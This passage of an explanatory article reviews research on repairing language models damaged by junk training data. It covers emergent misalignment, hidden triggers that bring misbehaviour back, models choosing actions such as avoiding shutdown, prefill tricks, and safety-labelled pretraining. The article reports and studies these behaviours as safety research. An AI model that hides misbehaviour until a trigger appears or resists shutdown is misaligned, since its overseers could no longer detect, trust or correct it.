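The best repaired models were still 17.3 points below the baseline on ARC-Challenge with reasoning, 9 points below it on RULER and 17.4 points worse on AdvBench. The share of each loss they recovered depends on the baseline, and the paper has two. On ARC-Challenge without reasoning, the original Llama scores 53.2 and Llama after training on 5,000 Alpaca examples scores 47.5.

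The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. On those questions, Llama scored 41.8 after training on control tweets and 48.0 after the Alpaca round that followed. That round recovered about half of the loss measured against the original model, but all of the loss measured against the Alpaca-tuned model. The junk-trained Llama rose from 36.6 to 40.9, which is a quarter of its loss against the original model and two-fifths against the Alpaca-tuned one.

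Xing and colleagues describe the remaining gaps relative to "the baseline" without saying which model that is. The AdvBench gap suggests that they mean the Alpaca-tuned model. The original Llama would probably score near 20 on AdvBench, so a gap of 17.4 from there would put the repaired model at about 37. That is far safer than the 61.4 that Alpaca tuning alone produces, and training on more Alpaca or web text is unlikely to have improved safety that much. The table therefore uses the Alpaca-tuned model as the baseline.

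| Test | Baseline | After junk | Remaining gap | Points recovered | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge with reasoning | 77.2 | 57.2 | 17.3 | 2.7 | 14% |
| RULER | 93.9 | 71.0 | 9.0 | 13.9 | 61% |
| AdvBench risk | 61.4 | 88.8 | 17.4 | 10.0 | 36% |

Retrieval recovered most and reasoning least, with safety in between. If the gaps refer to the original model instead, retrieval (RULER) recovered 56%, safety about three-quarters, and reasoning about a third. The reasoning figure assumes that Alpaca tuning lowered the model's score by as many points with reasoning as without. Safety recovers more than reasoning whichever model the gaps refer to, so these results don't support the idea that junk damages alignment more lastingly than capability.

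The margin is uncertain, however. The 10-point recovery on AdvBench is no larger than some differences between Llama models trained on nearly identical tweets. The 2.7 points on ARC-Challenge amount to about 32 questions. The smallest remaining gaps on the three tests may also come from different repairs, in which case no single model recovered by all three amounts.

The comparison also lacks a control. The baseline model was trained on 5,000 Alpaca examples, and the most heavily repaired model was trained on 50,000. Training on just 5,000 lowered Llama's direct accuracy on ARC-Challenge, so training on 50,000 might lower it further. A copy of Llama trained on all 50,000 examples and no tweets would show how much of the remaining 17.3-point gap is due to the Alpaca training.

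### Repairs without refusals

A bigger problem for safety is that none of the repair text gave Llama much practice in refusing. Xing and colleagues chose general-purpose data to see whether the damage would heal without practice on the tests themselves. That is a reasonable test of lasting harm to reasoning, but a poor test of whether the loss of refusals is permanent, because training on refusals might restore them.

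Alpaca may even have made the repair harder. Alpaca tuning alone had probably removed many of the starting model's refusals, so training on ten times as many helpful answers could be expected to reduce them further. The fall in risk is therefore surprising. Perhaps the extra training restored some of the model's assistant behavior, including refusals, or perhaps the fall was due to chance.

Xing and colleagues write in their abstract that the repairs "cannot restore baseline capability", and they describe the effect as deeply internalized. On safety, their experiment supports only the narrower claim that large amounts of ordinary text and instructions did not bring back Llama's refusals. One could test whether junk makes refusals harder to restore by training the junk-trained Llama and the starting model on the same refusal examples and comparing how many each needs to reach the same risk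 score. If the numbers were similar, the damage would be easy to repair, even though it survived everything Xing and colleagues tried.

### Re-alignment with 120 examples

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried a more targeted repair on models with emergent misalignment. They started with a copy of GPT-4o that had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They asked it 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and counted the answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

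About 120 examples of secure code reversed the effect of a much larger amount of bad data. They lowered the misalignment score to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, lowering the score to 0.5%, although it had nothing to do with code.

The repair was less complete on a broader set of tests. Every kind of misbehaviour became less common, but some were still above their original rates after 180 updates. The model repaired with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on a different subject mainly suppresses the broad misbehaviour, while training on the same subject comes closer to reversing the training that caused it.

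The mechanism they propose helps explain why so few examples were enough. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, and found one that activated strongly on quotations from morally dubious characters. This "toxic persona" feature became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o produce misaligned responses, and weakening it suppressed such responses in the misaligned copies. If the bad data mostly strengthened a character the model had learned in pretraining, a little good data could weaken it again.

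The finding doesn't transfer directly to the tweet experiment. AdvBench doesn't measure emergent misalignment, and Wang and colleagues warn that light fine-tuning may not correct other kinds of misalignment. Llama's loss of reasoning ability is a separate problem. But if its high psychopathy score came from a similar shift between characters, a few hundred examples of good answers might lower it, and testing this would take little compute.

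They also report a preliminary result closer to social media. After only 5 to 10 updates on ordinary human-written datasets, GPT-4o began to give slightly incoherent and misaligned answers. So text doesn't have to contain bad advice to produce a mild version of the effect.

### Misbehaviour that returns in context

A repaired model can look normal on standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its earlier training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. They asked it eight open questions unrelated to programming, 100 times each, first in the usual way and then with an added instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

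After 10,000 good examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers in the usual format. With the Python instruction, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate in the usual format. The original GPT-4o gave none under the same instruction. Across three training runs, this was about ten answers in 2,400, concentrated on two of the eight questions. The researchers also found the effect when they used Alpaca for the repair, and in another model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The effect seems to be real, but the repair had removed nearly all of the misbehaviour.

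Mixing good and bad examples in the same training run hid much more of the misalignment. With 20% insecure code and 80% good conversation, GPT-4o looked well behaved on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under the Python instruction. Even with 90% insecure code, it gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The model had learned from the mixture to misbehave when given the Python instruction. Good examples may therefore work better after the bad ones than alongside them, though the two experiments used different amounts of each.

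The trigger can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, but never to someone bored on a road trip. Its TruthfulQA score matched the original model's, so a check for general damage would have missed this.

Models need to be tested outside conversation as well. Dubiński and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who used chat-like prompts to give safety training to models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

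In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction that called it a malicious, evil assistant. This technique, inoculation prompting, gives the model a reason for the bad behaviour, so that it is less likely to behave that way in general. It worked fairly well when the model was tested with no instruction, but several harmless instructions brought the misbehaviour back. The model misbehaved especially often when it was told not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the post. That instruction is close to the wording xAI blamed for Grok's hateful replies in July 2025.

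The same instruction did not cause misbehavior in the original GPT-4.1 or in a copy trained on secure code. So an instruction like this can bring out a tendency that earlier training created. This makes it more plausible that Grok's training contributed to its replies, but insecure code is very different from posts on X, and the result doesn't show what happened inside Grok.

Nobody has looked for a similar trigger in models trained on tweets. The AdvBench requests don't look like posts, so a repaired Llama could pass that test and still comply with a harmful request written as a short, angry reply in a thread. A chatbot on a social media platform would receive such prompts constantly. Any test of a repair should therefore include requests written in the style of the junk posts.

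### Traits set during pretraining

Emergent misalignment comes from a brief round of fine-tuning late in a model's development. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether later training can also correct tendencies from pretraining. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying the text about AI in the training data. Some models were trained with an added 1% of synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations, others with documents in which AIs misbehave, and one on text from which a keyword filter had removed most discussion of AI.

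The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. The model with ordinary pretraining chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The rate was 31% for the filtered model, 51% with the documents about misbehaving AIs and 9% with those about well-behaved AIs. In scenarios that had no matching documents, the documents about well-behaved AIs still lowered the rate from 40% to 6%.

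All the models then received the same post-training, first on about 2.15 million example conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs. The difference therefore persisted after post-training on far more data than 50,000 Alpaca examples.

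Personality was easier to change. Tice and colleagues gave the models the TRAIT personality test and found that post-training removed most of the differences in narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. Psychopathy remained somewhat higher in two of the models, but the researchers consider that result inconclusive. The overall findings support the idea that fuller post-training might have lowered Llama's high psychopathy score. The parallel is imperfect because the synthetic documents described AI systems and did not imitate angry people.

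The differences in the scenario tests also survived harmless fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, and misalignment stayed near the level it had reached after post-training. They note that this doesn't fit the elasticity that Ji and colleagues described. But the tests had the models choose between two written actions, so refusals of harmful requests might still have weakened. Training on the good documents didn't protect the models against emergent misalignment.

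### Toxic text early and late

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues argue against removing bad text from pretraining, which might seem the obvious way to prevent lasting traces. As Tice and colleagues summarize the argument, a model that has read some toxic text forms a clearer internal representation of toxicity than one that has read none, so later training can target toxicity more easily.

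In *Alignment Pretraining*, the model that had read about misbehaving AIs throughout pretraining was slightly less safe than the ordinary model before post-training but safer afterward. With the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the post-trained model chose the misaligned action 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

Tice and colleagues also continued pretraining an already pretrained model on one billion tokens, half of them from documents about misbehaving AIs. Before post-training, its misalignment rate was 73.5%, 28.8 points above the ordinary model's. Post-training removed well over half of that gap, leaving between 6.5 and 10.8 points, depending on the instruction. The model was still worse off than the ordinary one, even though spreading the same kind of text throughout pretraining had left a model better off.

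*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* may support leaving some social media text in the original pretraining mix, but it gives little support for adding junk to a finished model, as continual pretraining on tweets does. The evidence that timing matters is thin, since Tice and colleagues trained each model only once and say they cannot explain several of the patterns they found.

### Safety labels inside the training text

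Another way to make safety last is to train the model to judge text from the start. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) divided pretraining documents into passages of about 100 words and used a small safety classifier to label each one "Safe" or "Unsafe", with a category such as violence for unsafe passages. They inserted each label after its passage and added an end-of-text marker after unsafe labels so that the model would learn to stop there. They used the same format in later instruction tuning.

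They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model in this way on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Both harmful and harmless fine-tuning damaged its safety less than they damaged the safety of a model with ordinary pretraining. It was also harder to trick by writing the first words of a harmful answer for it, which typically works on models with shallow alignment. A model that keeps checking what it has written can still stop after a harmful answer has begun.

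A second experiment shows why filtering may fall short. Li and colleagues invented a set of drugs and their effects, and labeled text harmful only if it started with a dangerous effect and named a drug that causes it. Text that started with a drug and described its side effects counted as safe. They trained small models on text about these drugs, then fine-tuned them on harmless data and measured how often they answered harmful questions.

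| Pretraining method | Harmful questions answered after harmless fine-tuning | Accuracy on safe questions |
|---|---|---|
| Remove harmful text | 43.2% | 73.5% |
| Remove all text on dangerous effects | close to 0% | 53.9% |
| Remove harmful text and add safety labels | 2.2% | 75.0% |

The first model was trained on no harmful sentences, but it had learned that a certain drug causes heart failure and could work backward from that fact to name a drug that would cause it. Removing every mention of dangerous effects prevented this but lowered accuracy on safe questions by nearly 20 points. Rewriting the harmful text in a safer form was less effective than removing it, and the model answered 62.0% of harmful questions.

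These models were tiny and their world had an exact definition of harm, whereas real classifiers make mistakes. Continual pretraining on raw posts might also erode the labelling habit, since the posts would contain no labels. A natural test of the method on social media data would be to insert labels into the posts as well, which would give the model practice in judging text throughout the new training.

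### Filtering posts and mixing in safety examples

Xing and colleagues propose screening data by engagement before continual pretraining. By their own figures, a simple popularity filter would do little to preserve refusals. Very popular posts are so rare that removing them would leave a training set almost identical to the random tweets, and training on those weakened Llama's refusals nearly as much as training on junk did.

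Stricter rules for selecting posts seem to work better but discard more text. Posts with no reactions make up 39% of the collection's tokens and harmed Llama less than random tweets did. Posts over 100 tokens make up only 4%, but they did even less harm and left AdvBench risk almost unchanged. For a developer who must use social media text, favoring longer posts seems more useful than limiting popularity, at least for Llama.

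Limiting the share of junk may also be enough. When short, popular posts made up a fifth of the training text, Llama scored almost the same as with none. However, that experiment diluted the junk with long, unpopular posts rather than ordinary ones. The results on hidden misbehaviour also make a good score on standard tests less reassuring.

Internal measurements might detect changes that such tests miss. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into good ones, the toxic persona feature became more active with as little as 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misbehaviour became visible only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. They recommend taking particular care to check the data used near the end of training, when continual pretraining usually takes place.

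A developer can also add good examples to the new text, but in the SafeAnchor experiments, 10% safety data preserved only part of a model's safety. The choice of examples probably matters. Dubiński and colleagues report that Kaczér and colleagues compared several defences against emergent misalignment and got the best results by mixing in instruction examples to which an aligned model would assign a high probability and a misaligned model a low one. But Dubiński and colleagues warn that because this is still a form of mixing, some misbehaviour may stay hidden until a trigger appears.

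*Alignment Pretraining* provides the closest evidence on continual pretraining. Tice and colleagues continued one model's pretraining on a billion tokens, half of them from documents about well-behaved AIs. After post-training, the model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time with no added instruction, compared with 34.9% for the ordinary model. Its average score on seven capability tests was about 2 points lower, and its score on one of them, MMLU, was 6 points lower. In another of the paper's experiments, fictional stories about kind AI companions helped much less than documents about specific dilemmas. The other half of the added text was a replay of earlier, mostly high-quality training data rather than social media posts, and the documents about well-behaved AIs made up a far larger share of the mixture than most developers would want to give them.
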